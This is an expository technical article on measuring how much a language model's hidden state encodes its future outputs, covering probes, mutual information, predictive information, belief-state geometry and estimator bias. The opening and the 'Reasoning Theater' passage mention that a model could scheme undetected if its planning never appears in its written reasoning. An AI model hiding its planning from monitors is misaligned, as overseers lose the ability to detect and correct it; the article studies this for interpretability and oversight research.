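# Measuring How Much of a Language Model's Future Behavior Its Current State Encodes

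## What it means for a model's state to encode its future behavior

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before it writes a word, the numbers inside the network may already carry information about that word, or about the answer, the rhyme or the length of text still many words ahead. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, want to measure how much information these numbers carry because it bears on whether models work out parts of a text in advance. It also matters to people who monitor models, who often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. That check is less useful if the model reached its answer before writing the reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that a model could scheme without alerting its monitors if its planning doesn't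 appear in its written text.

### From prefix to next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies GPT-J, which has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The prefix is all the text the model has processed so far, including both the prompt and the output. The network turns each token of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). At each layer, the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. "The state" is a looser term for when the exact location does not matter.

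The network uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends that token to the prefix and runs the network again, a process called autoregressive generation. Pal and colleagues give the example "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". The state at "in" has to yield "New", and the simplest version of the question is whether it also holds information about "York".

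### Uncertainty in bits

The outcome, Y, is the feature of the later output being predicted. Its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the uncertainty about Y in bits. It is zero if the outcome is certain and two if four outcomes are equally likely. The conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. The mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

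These formulas require the true probabilities, which researchers seldom have. Researchers can instead train a predictor and record its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this loss is at least as large as the conditional entropy, and the difference between them measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that H(Y) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information.

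Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and chooses A, B, C and D equally often. Midway through its reasoning, half of the prefixes already determine the answer. In the other half, one letter has probability 1/2, another has 1/4, and the remaining two have 1/8 each. Each letter is the most likely one equally often across these questions. A mediocre predictor assigns 1/2 to the correct letter when the answer is determined and 1/4 to every letter when it is not.

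| Case | True probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Predictor's probabilities | Predictor's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix unknown | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.000 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.000 |
| Settled prefix | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.000 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.000 |
| Open prefix | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.750 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.000 |
| Average over prefixes | | 0.875 | | 1.500 |
| Reduction from 2 bits | | **1.125** | | **0.500** |

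The prefix carries 1.125 bits of information about the answer, and the predictor recovers 0.5 of them. The predictor misses the other 0.625 bits even though the prefix contains them.

### Nothing in the state that the prefix lacks

The data processing inequality states that computing on data cannot add information about anything else: for any function f, I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). It applies to hidden states because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out, each hidden state in a model whose attention runs only left to right depends on the prefix alone. If X is the prefix and S is the state, then I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). The state gives no extra information about Y to someone who already has the whole prefix, because the prefix leaves no uncertainty about a state computed from it: I(S; Y | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | X, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0.

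In principle, the state discards almost nothing from the prefix, so the information it keeps reveals little about the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for standard models of this type, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never give the same final state at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee, but otherwise I(S; Y) = I(X; Y) for every outcome Y, where S is the state and X is the prefix. The proof covers untrained networks too. By this measure, the final state of a network with random weights encodes exactly as much about tomorrow's weather report, or about another model's next answer, as the final state of the best model reading the same text.

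Pimentel and colleagues had met the same problem with BERT, an earlier model that turns sentences into vectors. They proved that its vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, and conceded that this makes searching for grammar in the vectors look nonsensical. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took this as a reason to drop mutual information as the goal. They suggest that if every possible sentence were given a serial number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vector has, even though it would be much harder to use.

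We can fix this problem by specifying which predictors are allowed to use the state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, these are fully informative about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to any ordinary analyst. The paper therefore fixes a family of allowed predictors and defines usable information (V-information in the literature) as how much the input lowers the loss of the best predictor in the family. Decryption raises usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. In the table above, 0.5 bits is the usable information if no predictor in the chosen family does better.

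In practice, measurements behave like estimates of usable information, even when they are meant to estimate total information. When Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in Turkish, their best predictor left 0.36 bits of uncertainty using BERT's vectors, but only 0.23 bits using simpler vectors that ignore context. In theory, adding context cannot increase uncertainty, but it did here with a limited training set.

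### Present, extractable, used

"The state encodes the answer" can mean several things, and the literature often switches between these meanings. It may mean that the information is present, so that some predictor, however powerful, could predict the outcome better with the state than without it. It may mean that a simple predictor can extract the information. This is typically a probe, a small predictor trained on the hidden states of the frozen language model. Or it may mean that the model uses the information, so that altering that part of the state would change what the model later writes.

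If a prefix is informative, the model's state almost automatically contains information about its future behavior, but that information can be useless in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from one layer's hidden states at all positions. The text is also recoverable in principle from the final vector alone, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

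Probes also commonly extract information that a model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they kept only training sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data; guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With random word vectors, accuracy for the same type of encoder fell to about 61%. These were small networks of an older design, but a probe's success does not by itself show that a model uses the information, whatever the model's size. The experiments in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a property from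 the representation, recorded how the model's predictions changed, and found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee that the model used the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides its whole subject between how a feature becomes readable and how later computation uses it.

A model can also use encoded information to varying degrees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found that a model's leaning toward "yes" or "no" was easy to read from its hidden states. Altering those states shifted the leaning but did not reliably flip the model's final answer.

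A probe's failure to decode something from a model's state does not prove that the state doesn't encode it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode from a model's activations how a route the model had not chosen would continue, and got 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Although the method had passed its positive controls, Sion treats the result as a limit of that method in that setting and does not conclude that the model held nothing about the other route. This seems right, since a different method might have succeeded.

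### Lookahead, commitment and latent commitment

Lookahead is information in the model's current state about outcomes beyond the next token. Commitment is the degree to which the prefix has already settled an outcome, as shown by agreement among new continuations sampled from that prefix. Measuring lookahead requires a method for decoding information from the state, but one can in principle measure commitment by sampling continuations, without examining the model's internals.

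A model's state can predict a later output without the model having planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its states could predict the tenth number perfectly, and every resampled continuation would agree. But the model only has to add two at each step, so it doesn't have to represent 18 when it outputs 2. Because the tenth number is always 18, its entropy is zero, and so is the mutual information between the state and that number, even though the probe is perfectly accurate. If the model instead starts from one of eight even numbers at random, the tenth number has three bits of entropy. Any state that holds the current number and its place in the sequence carries all three bits, but the model still has no plan. For planning, Hanna and Ameisen require a representation that causes the later token and also shapes the words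 leading up to it. Showing this requires an intervention.

Latent commitment is commitment that can be read from the hidden state but that a specified outside reader of the text cannot yet detect. The counting model has none, because anyone reading the text can see what comes next. We have to specify the reader because someone with the model's weights and enough computing power could rerun the model on the text and recover every hidden state, so no commitment would be latent to them.

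In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from partway through the written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, while a second language model that read only the text could not name the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text reader both began near chance and improved at about the same rate. The size of the MMLU-Redux gap probably depends in part on the text reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues asked it whether the reasoning had indicated an answer, and let it reply "N/A" so that it would not solve the question itself. A reader that tried to solve the easy recall questions would presumably have closed a good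 part of the gap.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, comparing probes of a model's state with a predictor trained on text. The probes predicted the model's coming decision at several points in the reasoning, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Through three quarters of the reasoning they scored 0.64 to 0.68, statistically no better than the text-only predictor's 0.631. They reached 0.976 at the very end, but the written explanation was complete by then, and the state may simply have carried a copy of it.

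### Which future?

The measured amount of future behavior that a model's state encodes depends on whether a person or the model wrote the continuation. Human-written passages are convenient to use, but a probe trained on them measures how well the state predicts other people's writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the two kinds of continuation for four families of models. On human text, the models' average loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the passage went on. When the models continued the passage themselves, before any instruction tuning, their uncertainty per token climbed steadily, a sign that small errors were building up. Instruction tuning lowered that uncertainty, and lowered it too far in the largest models, so the models' own text differed from human text both before and after tuning.

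A third possible target is the correct answer, but this can also differ from what the model writes. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, comparing two sums, the model was right 84% of the time. In eight cases where it was wrong, its internal preference still settled early on the answer it was going to give. The target for a claim about future behavior therefore has to be what the model itself goes on to write.

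Some of a model's future behavior cannot be predicted from its state, because sampling is random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe sampling as adding independent random noise to the model's score for each token and choosing the token with the highest total. All the randomness in the text comes from this noise, and the noise at later steps is independent of everything the model has computed so far. If a prompt makes a model write "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, its state can encode the even odds but not which word will come up. Any method that reads the state can therefore recover at most the information that the whole prefix carries about the outcome. Researchers estimate this ceiling by sampling many continuations from the same prefix.

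Greedy decoding removes the noise, but it also makes the entire output follow from the prompt. Every rerun from a midpoint therefore gives the same ending, which shows only that the procedure is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a "yes" phrase and a "no" phrase at each point before the verdict. In their main tests, the model's preference settled permanently 17 to 31 tokens, on average, before the answer became visible. However, the comparison concerns a verdict given immediately, and a model that still has reasoning to write might reach a different one.

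## Predictive information: how much of the past matters for the future

A model's state can carry no more information about later text than the prefix does, so it helps to know how much the prefix carries. The amount ranges from none in a series of coin flips to a lot in a novel, where the first half makes much of the second half easier to guess. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define predictive information as the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future. It is a property of the sequence, so in principle we can calculate it without examining any model. Many researchers call it excess entropy, especially when the past and future both extend without limit.

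### Why the proportional part cancels

Let S(T) be the entropy of a stretch of T symbols. The mutual information between two variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. If the statistics of the sequence stay the same over time, the entropy of a stretch depends only on its length. A past of T symbols and a future of T′ symbols therefore share

I(T, T′) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

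We can write S(T) = hT + S₁(T), where the entropy rate h is the uncertainty that each new symbol adds in the long run, and S₁(T) is a remainder that grows more slowly than T. The terms proportional to length cancel in the shared information, since hT + hT′ − h(T + T′) = 0, leaving only the remainders. As the length of the future, T′, grows without limit, the shared information approaches S₁(T).

The proportional part cancels because it consists of fresh randomness, which carries no information about later symbols. A thousand fair coin flips have 1,000 bits of entropy, but they don't help predict later flips, because S(T) is exactly T and the remainder is zero. In any sequence with some lasting randomness, the fraction of the past's entropy that helps predict the future shrinks toward zero as the past gets longer.

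Bialek and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the remainder can behave. It can level off at a finite value, grow with the logarithm of the length, or grow as a power of the length. They illustrated this with three simulated chains of a billion spins, which are units that point either up or down and affect one another:

- In the first chain, only neighbors interacted, and the strength of the interaction never changed. Anyone who knows the latest spin learns nothing more from the earlier ones, so S₁ stayed constant.
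- In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. A longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current strength, and S₁ grew logarithmically.
- In the third, distant spins interacted too, with strengths that also changed. Longer stretches revealed weaker and more distant interactions, so there was always more to learn. S₁ grew as a power of the length.

If the rule behind a sequence contains K unknown numbers, the predictive information grows logarithmically, as (K/2) log₂ N, where N is the number of observations. For a coin of unknown bias, K is 1, so each doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit of information about future flips.

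### The least that a predictor must remember

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, describes what a predictor needs to remember about the past. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future, so a predictor that knows only the causal state does as well as one that remembers the entire past. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017) describes the causal states as the minimal information from the past that prediction requires. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity, C. The excess entropy, E, which "sets the bar for prediction" according to *The Past and the Future in the Present* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2010), is the information that the whole past shares with the whole future.

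The golden mean process is a simple example that produces 0s and 1s, but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1. Only the last symbol matters for the future, so there are two causal states, one for pasts that end in 1 and one for pasts that end in 0. The process moves from the first state to the second half the time, and always returns at the next step. The first state is therefore twice as common as the second, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

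- **Statistical complexity:** C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.9183 bits.
- **Entropy rate:** the next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty after a 1 and none after a 0, so h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 0.6667 bits per symbol.
- **Excess entropy:** Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, give the formula E = C − Rh for chains of spins whose interactions reach R places. Here R = 1, so E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits.

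The first formula gives the same answer. A single symbol has entropy S(1) = 0.9183 bits. The three possible pairs, 11, 10 and 01, are equally likely, so S(2) = log₂ 3 = 1.5850 bits. One past symbol and one future symbol therefore share 0.9183 + 0.9183 − 1.5850 = 0.2516 bits. Longer stretches share no more than this. For example, S(4) = 2.9183 bits, so two symbols on each side also share 1.5850 + 1.5850 − 2.9183 = 0.2516 bits.

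A predictor of this process thus has to store 0.918 bits, even though the past and the future share only about a quarter of a bit. It has to record whether the last symbol was a 0, because the odds for the next symbol depend on it. But two times out of three the next symbol is a 1, and a 1 is equally likely to have followed a 0 or another 1. In those cases, it is impossible to tell from the future symbols which one the predictor had recorded.

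Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, made this gap precise by also running the sequence backward. A reverse causal state groups together all futures that imply the same probabilities for the past. They proved that the excess entropy equals the mutual information between the forward and reverse causal states. The forward state can replace the past in the calculation because it keeps everything in the past that bears on the future. The reverse state can then replace the future because it keeps everything in the future that bears on the past, and so on the forward state, which is computed from the past. The excess entropy can therefore be calculated from a set of states, sometimes only a handful, instead of two endless sequences. For the golden mean process, the forward state is the last symbol and the reverse state is the next one.

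It follows that C = E + H(forward state | reverse state). The last term is the stored information that cannot be recovered from the future. In the golden mean process it is 0.6667 bits. Crutchfield and colleagues also analyzed a "random insertion process", which emits a random bit and then a 1, but inserts another random bit before the 1 if the first bit was 0. With fair bits, its causal states hold about 1.52 bits, of which 1.25 are shared with the future. Some processes store a lot of information even though their past and future share almost none, so the total information in a state can greatly overstate how much it holds about the future.

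A strictly alternating sequence lies at the other extreme. If it is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, S(T) is 1 bit at every length, and the past and the future share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

| Sequence | Entropy rate, h (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity, C (bits) | Excess entropy, E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Golden mean | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Random insertion | 0.60 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
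| Strict alternation | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The alternating sequence has about four times the predictive information of the golden mean process, but a machine can produce it without planning, by writing the opposite of the last symbol. Hanna and Ameisen give a similar example of a model that counts in twos without planning.

Predictive information can be much larger without any planning. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) describes a text consisting of one randomly chosen token repeated forever. With GPT-J's vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, the text's past and future share log₂ 50,400, or about 15.6, bits of information. Separate probes for each of the next 100 tokens could each recover 15.6 bits, but adding their scores to get 1,560 would count the same 15.6 bits 100 times. Scores for separate later tokens therefore do not add up to the information about the future as a whole.

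### How the shared information grows in text

Text appears to show the third kind of growth. Ellison and colleagues cite work in which the excess entropy of natural language grows as the square root of the number of characters. Chen and colleagues review several estimates of the exponent, the power to which the length is raised. Hilberg's original estimate in 1990 was about 0.5, from sequences of up to 100 characters. A later study estimated 0.95 by using compression programs on millions of tokens, but Chen and colleagues consider this too high because no program compresses language perfectly. A third estimate was 0.82, but its method also found that 50 tokens shared more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the longer stretch contains the shorter one.

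Chen and colleagues used the language model LLaMA 3.1 405B to estimate how much information the two parts of a text share. They took passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919, split each in two, and had the model give the second part a probability with and without the first part as context. The average difference between the two log probabilities estimates the shared information. A second estimator compared the second part's probability after its true beginning with its probability after the beginning of another passage. Both estimates grew as a power of text length over thousands of tokens. In fits for unequal splits, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, so doubling the length of a text raises the shared information by roughly 50 to 80 percent.

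I trust the shape of this growth more than the exact exponent. LLaMA 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 gave lower estimates for long passages than the 405B model did. Chen and colleagues argue that even their best figures are probably too low, because a model's probabilities are least accurate when it has to use a long context. People also wrote the passages, and a model's own text may have a different exponent.

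If the shared information keeps growing with the length of the text, a model needs a growing memory to capture it. Chen and colleagues prove that the information a model can carry from the first half of a text to the second is at most proportional to the size of what it retains from the first half, plus a small term for the current token. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, stores key and value vectors for every earlier position and uses them at each new step, so its memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba instead compresses the past into a state of fixed size. In tests on passages of 4,096 tokens from the old books, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million performed about equally well early in the passage, but the transformer did better by the end.

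For a transformer, then, this minimum applies to everything the model has stored across all earlier positions. The hidden state at the latest position does not need to hold all of that information in readable form, because later steps can attend to the earlier positions directly. A probe that reads a single hidden state may therefore find much less information than the text's past and future share, even when the model predicts very well.

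### Belief states inside transformers

The theory specifies what information an optimal predictor must keep, but trained networks are not optimal, and they could keep that information in any form. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in small transformers trained on data they had generated with hidden Markov models. These models are random generators that move among a few internal states and emit a token at each move. We call these internal states "generator states" to distinguish them from the network's hidden states.

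An observer who knows the generator's rules but sees only its tokens cannot be sure which state the generator is in. The best the observer can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each generator state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one generator state to another. If the belief state is the row vector η, seeing x changes it to η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

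One of the paper's examples is a generator that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. If an observer has seen only "01", the random bit must come next, because a 0 followed by a 1 can come only from the fixed part of the cycle. If the observer has instead seen only "10", then either the 0 was the random bit and the fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random bit and the fixed 1 comes next, with equal probability. The next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either prefix, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 after "10".

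This is why training on the next token alone can teach a model about tokens further ahead. The two prefixes call for the same prediction now but different predictions one step later, so a model that discarded the difference between them would predict worse at that later step. For recurrent networks, which pass a single state from step to step, earlier theoretical work proves that the best possible next-token prediction requires all the information about the past that helps predict the entire future. Shai and colleagues treat the equivalent claim for transformers as a hypothesis, and expect the information to be spread across layers.

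The first generator Shai and colleagues used, Mess3, has three states and emits three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final-layer activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training and also appeared in held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that the map was flexible enough to produce the fractal from any data.

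However, Mess3 cannot show whether a network encodes information beyond the next token, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly. A second generator can, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. Distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between their representations in the network (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers, so a probe of the final layer alone would have missed it.

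These generators had at most five states and three tokens. Good prediction also does not require this layout, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second generator perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Later, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studied how a network's architecture shapes the way it carries out optimal prediction. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two simple agents that responded to each other. The networks kept a separate, linearly readable belief about each agent, with R² of at least 0.992. For two agents with three states each, where one agent's last action can take three values, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions in total, compared with 26 for a joint belief. Inserting a different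 belief about one agent moved the next-token prediction about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied, although the method did not work well for every process.

Large language models show a similar pattern when they learn a process from the prompt alone. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences of random-looking letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These figures somewhat overstate the result, because even on sequences with little or no memory, probes recovered a surprisingly large share of the beliefs that the same letters would have implied in the original process. But the fit was better on the real sequences for most processes, and in two of the four families the activations predicted the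 beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did.

Nobody yet knows whether the large models use this extra information. When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief in the last third of a model's layers, its next-letter prediction changed to match. But a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, which could explain the change. They say it is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

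The evidence from ordinary text is weaker still, because nobody knows what the generator states would be. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Beliefs about a few alternatives would form such a shape. Of 13 candidates, five passed the main test, in which a point's position within the shape had to predict the next token better than any single feature. Steering the model toward a corner of the shape also gave a convincing result in only one of those five. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

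### Why a large value is the default

Good prediction alone can explain why a model's state contains a lot of information about the future. To predict text as well as possible, a model has to retain everything in the past that is relevant to what comes next, and in natural text the amount of relevant information grows with the text's length. The belief about the 0, 1, random-bit cycle contains information about several tokens ahead, but it represents only the generator's position in the cycle.

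When a model generates the text itself, its stored state and the current token together hold all the information that the earlier text carries about the later text. This is true even of a model with random weights, because it computes each later token from only what it has stored, the current token and fresh sampling noise. A large amount of predictive information is therefore not evidence of deliberate planning.

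The theory does not determine where in the network the information will be or how early a simple probe can read it. A transformer could leave the information that determines a later word unprocessed in its stored vectors and compute the word only when it is due. If a hidden state many tokens earlier already contains the word in readable form, optimal prediction alone does not explain why. Only training experiments can show whether the network learned to encode the word early to prepare for later predictions or as a by-product of predicting the current token.

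## Estimating mutual information from samples, and why estimates go wrong

We could calculate the predictive information of the golden mean process exactly because we knew its rules. With a language model, a researcher usually has only samples, each pairing a hidden state with the outcome that followed it. Hidden states are long vectors, and both they and long continuations almost never repeat, so the researcher sees most combinations once or not at all. Some methods then give a positive estimate when the true mutual information is zero, and others greatly underestimate it when it is large.

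### Counting

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, sorts the data into discrete categories and counts them. The researcher replaces each hidden state with the number of the nearest vector in a codebook, a fixed list of representative vectors, and similarly maps each outcome to one of a fixed set of symbols. The researcher then counts how often each code occurs with each symbol, divides by the number of samples, N, and uses these frequencies as if they were the true probabilities in I(S; Y) = H(S) + H(Y) − H(S, Y).

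This estimate is usually too high. Suppose we toss two fair coins together, twice. The coins are independent, so their mutual information is zero. But one time in four, both coins land on a different side the second time. Each side of the first coin has then appeared with only one side of the second, and the plug-in estimate is 1 bit. In all other cases it is zero, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits. More tosses shrink the error but don't remove it, because the plug-in estimate is never negative and chance nearly always makes the observed table deviate from perfect independence.

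Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are equal. On average, the plug-in entropy falls short of the true entropy by the expected divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. With m possible cells and many samples, this is about (m − 1)/2N nats. If there are Kx codes for the state and Ky symbols for the outcome, the joint table has KxKy cells. The joint entropy enters the formula with a minus sign, so the bias of the mutual information is

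−(Kx − 1)/2N − (Ky − 1)/2N + (KxKy − 1)/2N = (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1)/2N nats.

With 256 codes, 64 symbols and 100,000 samples, this gives 255 × 63 / 200,000 = 0.080 nats, or about 0.12 bits. An estimate of 0.12 bits in such an experiment would therefore not be evidence that the codes and symbols share any information.

The estimate can also be biased downward. If the outcome is an exact copy of the code, all three entropies are equal and the estimate reduces to the plug-in entropy of the code, which is too low. Paninski shows that the bias can also be downward whenever most of the probability falls in a small part of the table.

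### When cells outnumber samples

The table below shows what happens with fewer samples when the 256 codes and 64 symbols are independent and uniformly distributed, so the true mutual information is zero in every row.

| Samples | Bias according to the formula (bits) | Actual average plug-in estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 11.59 | 3.85 |

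With 1,000 samples, the formula gives more than 6 bits, which is impossible for information about one of 64 symbols. The formula assumes that each cell's observed frequency is close to its true probability. Here the average cell contains 0.06 samples, so most cells are empty and nearly all the others hold a single sample, about 16 times the expected number. The joint entropy estimated from 1,000 samples can't exceed log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. Here it is about 9.91 bits, although the true value is 14. The separate entropies of the code and the symbol come out nearly right, at about 7.80 and 5.95 bits. The mutual information estimate is therefore about 7.80 + 5.95 − 9.91, or roughly 3.85 bits, when the true value is zero.

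A finer codebook increases the upward bias of the plug-in estimate. If every sample has its own code, each code occurs with only one outcome, so the estimate equals the entropy of the observed outcomes, even if the vectors are pure noise.

There are several standard corrections for this bias. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m̂ − 1)/2N to each entropy estimate, where m̂ is the number of cells that contain at least one sample. The jackknife recomputes the entropy with each sample left out in turn and uses the changes to extrapolate to a larger sample. In *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, Panzeri and Treves (1996) calculate the average error directly for recordings of neurons, where data are also scarce. These corrections help when the bias is modest. In the example with 1,000 samples, Miller–Madow lowers the false 3.85 bits only to about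 3.4. Paninski proves that when samples are extremely scarce, Miller–Madow removes just half a nat of the bias in an entropy estimate, and the jackknife removes one nat.

Error bars don't reveal an estimator's bias. Paninski shows that if the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of samples, the bias of all three common estimators (plug-in, Miller–Madow and jackknife) stays the same size while their variance shrinks toward zero. Repeated experiments, or resamples of the same data, would then give nearly the same wrong estimate. Paninski therefore asks researchers to report both the number of cells and the number of samples.

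Paninski also proves that no estimator of entropy or mutual information is unbiased for every distribution, because the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in the cell probabilities, and entropy, which contains logarithms, is not. If the number of samples grows more slowly than the number of cells raised to some exponent below one, no estimator converges to the true value for all distributions. Almost no cell then contains more than a few samples, so the data reduce to a few counts of how many cells contain one sample, how many contain two, and so on.

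Paninski's own estimator makes better use of those numbers by weighting them to keep the worst possible error small. On one family of test distributions, with 50 samples and 200 cells, its largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, describes entropy estimators for severely undersampled data that have no bias for a special set of parameters. Paninski's proof rules this out for any fixed formula that uses only the sample, so those parameters presumably depend on the unknown probabilities.

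### Nearest neighbors

Some methods avoid a codebook by measuring distances between samples. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced the best-known one, KSG, in 2004. For each sample, KSG finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where two samples are close only if both their states and their outcomes are close. It then separately counts the samples whose states are within that distance (n_s) and the samples whose outcomes are within that distance (n_y).

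If states and outcomes are independent, the share of samples that are close in both state and outcome should be about the product of the shares that are close in each, so k/N ≈ (n_s/N)(n_y/N). A larger share means that samples with close states tend to have close outcomes. The mutual information is roughly the average of ln[kN/(n_s n_y)], and KSG replaces the logarithms with a similar function that corrects for small counts. With 10,000 samples and k = 5, the logarithm is almost zero when n_s and n_y are both 224, and ln 20, or about 3 nats, when both are 50.

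This works only if the probabilities barely change within the distance to the k-th neighbor. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why that fails in high dimensions. Suppose each coordinate has a range A, and the smallest detail in the distribution has size a. Resolving that detail everywhere requires many more than (A/a)ᴰ samples, where D is the total number of dimensions. If A/a is only 2, ten dimensions require well over 1,000 samples, which is easy to collect. A hidden state of GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions, which would require many more than 10¹²³³ samples.

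The coordinates of hidden states depend on one another, so the real requirement is surely smaller. But Abdelaleem and colleagues say that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten total dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a sample's nearest neighbor may be almost as far away as a typical sample, and the neighbor's outcome is then weak evidence about the local probabilities. KSG estimates also can't go much above ln(N/k) nats, because n_s and n_y can't fall much below k.

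### Bounds from trained functions

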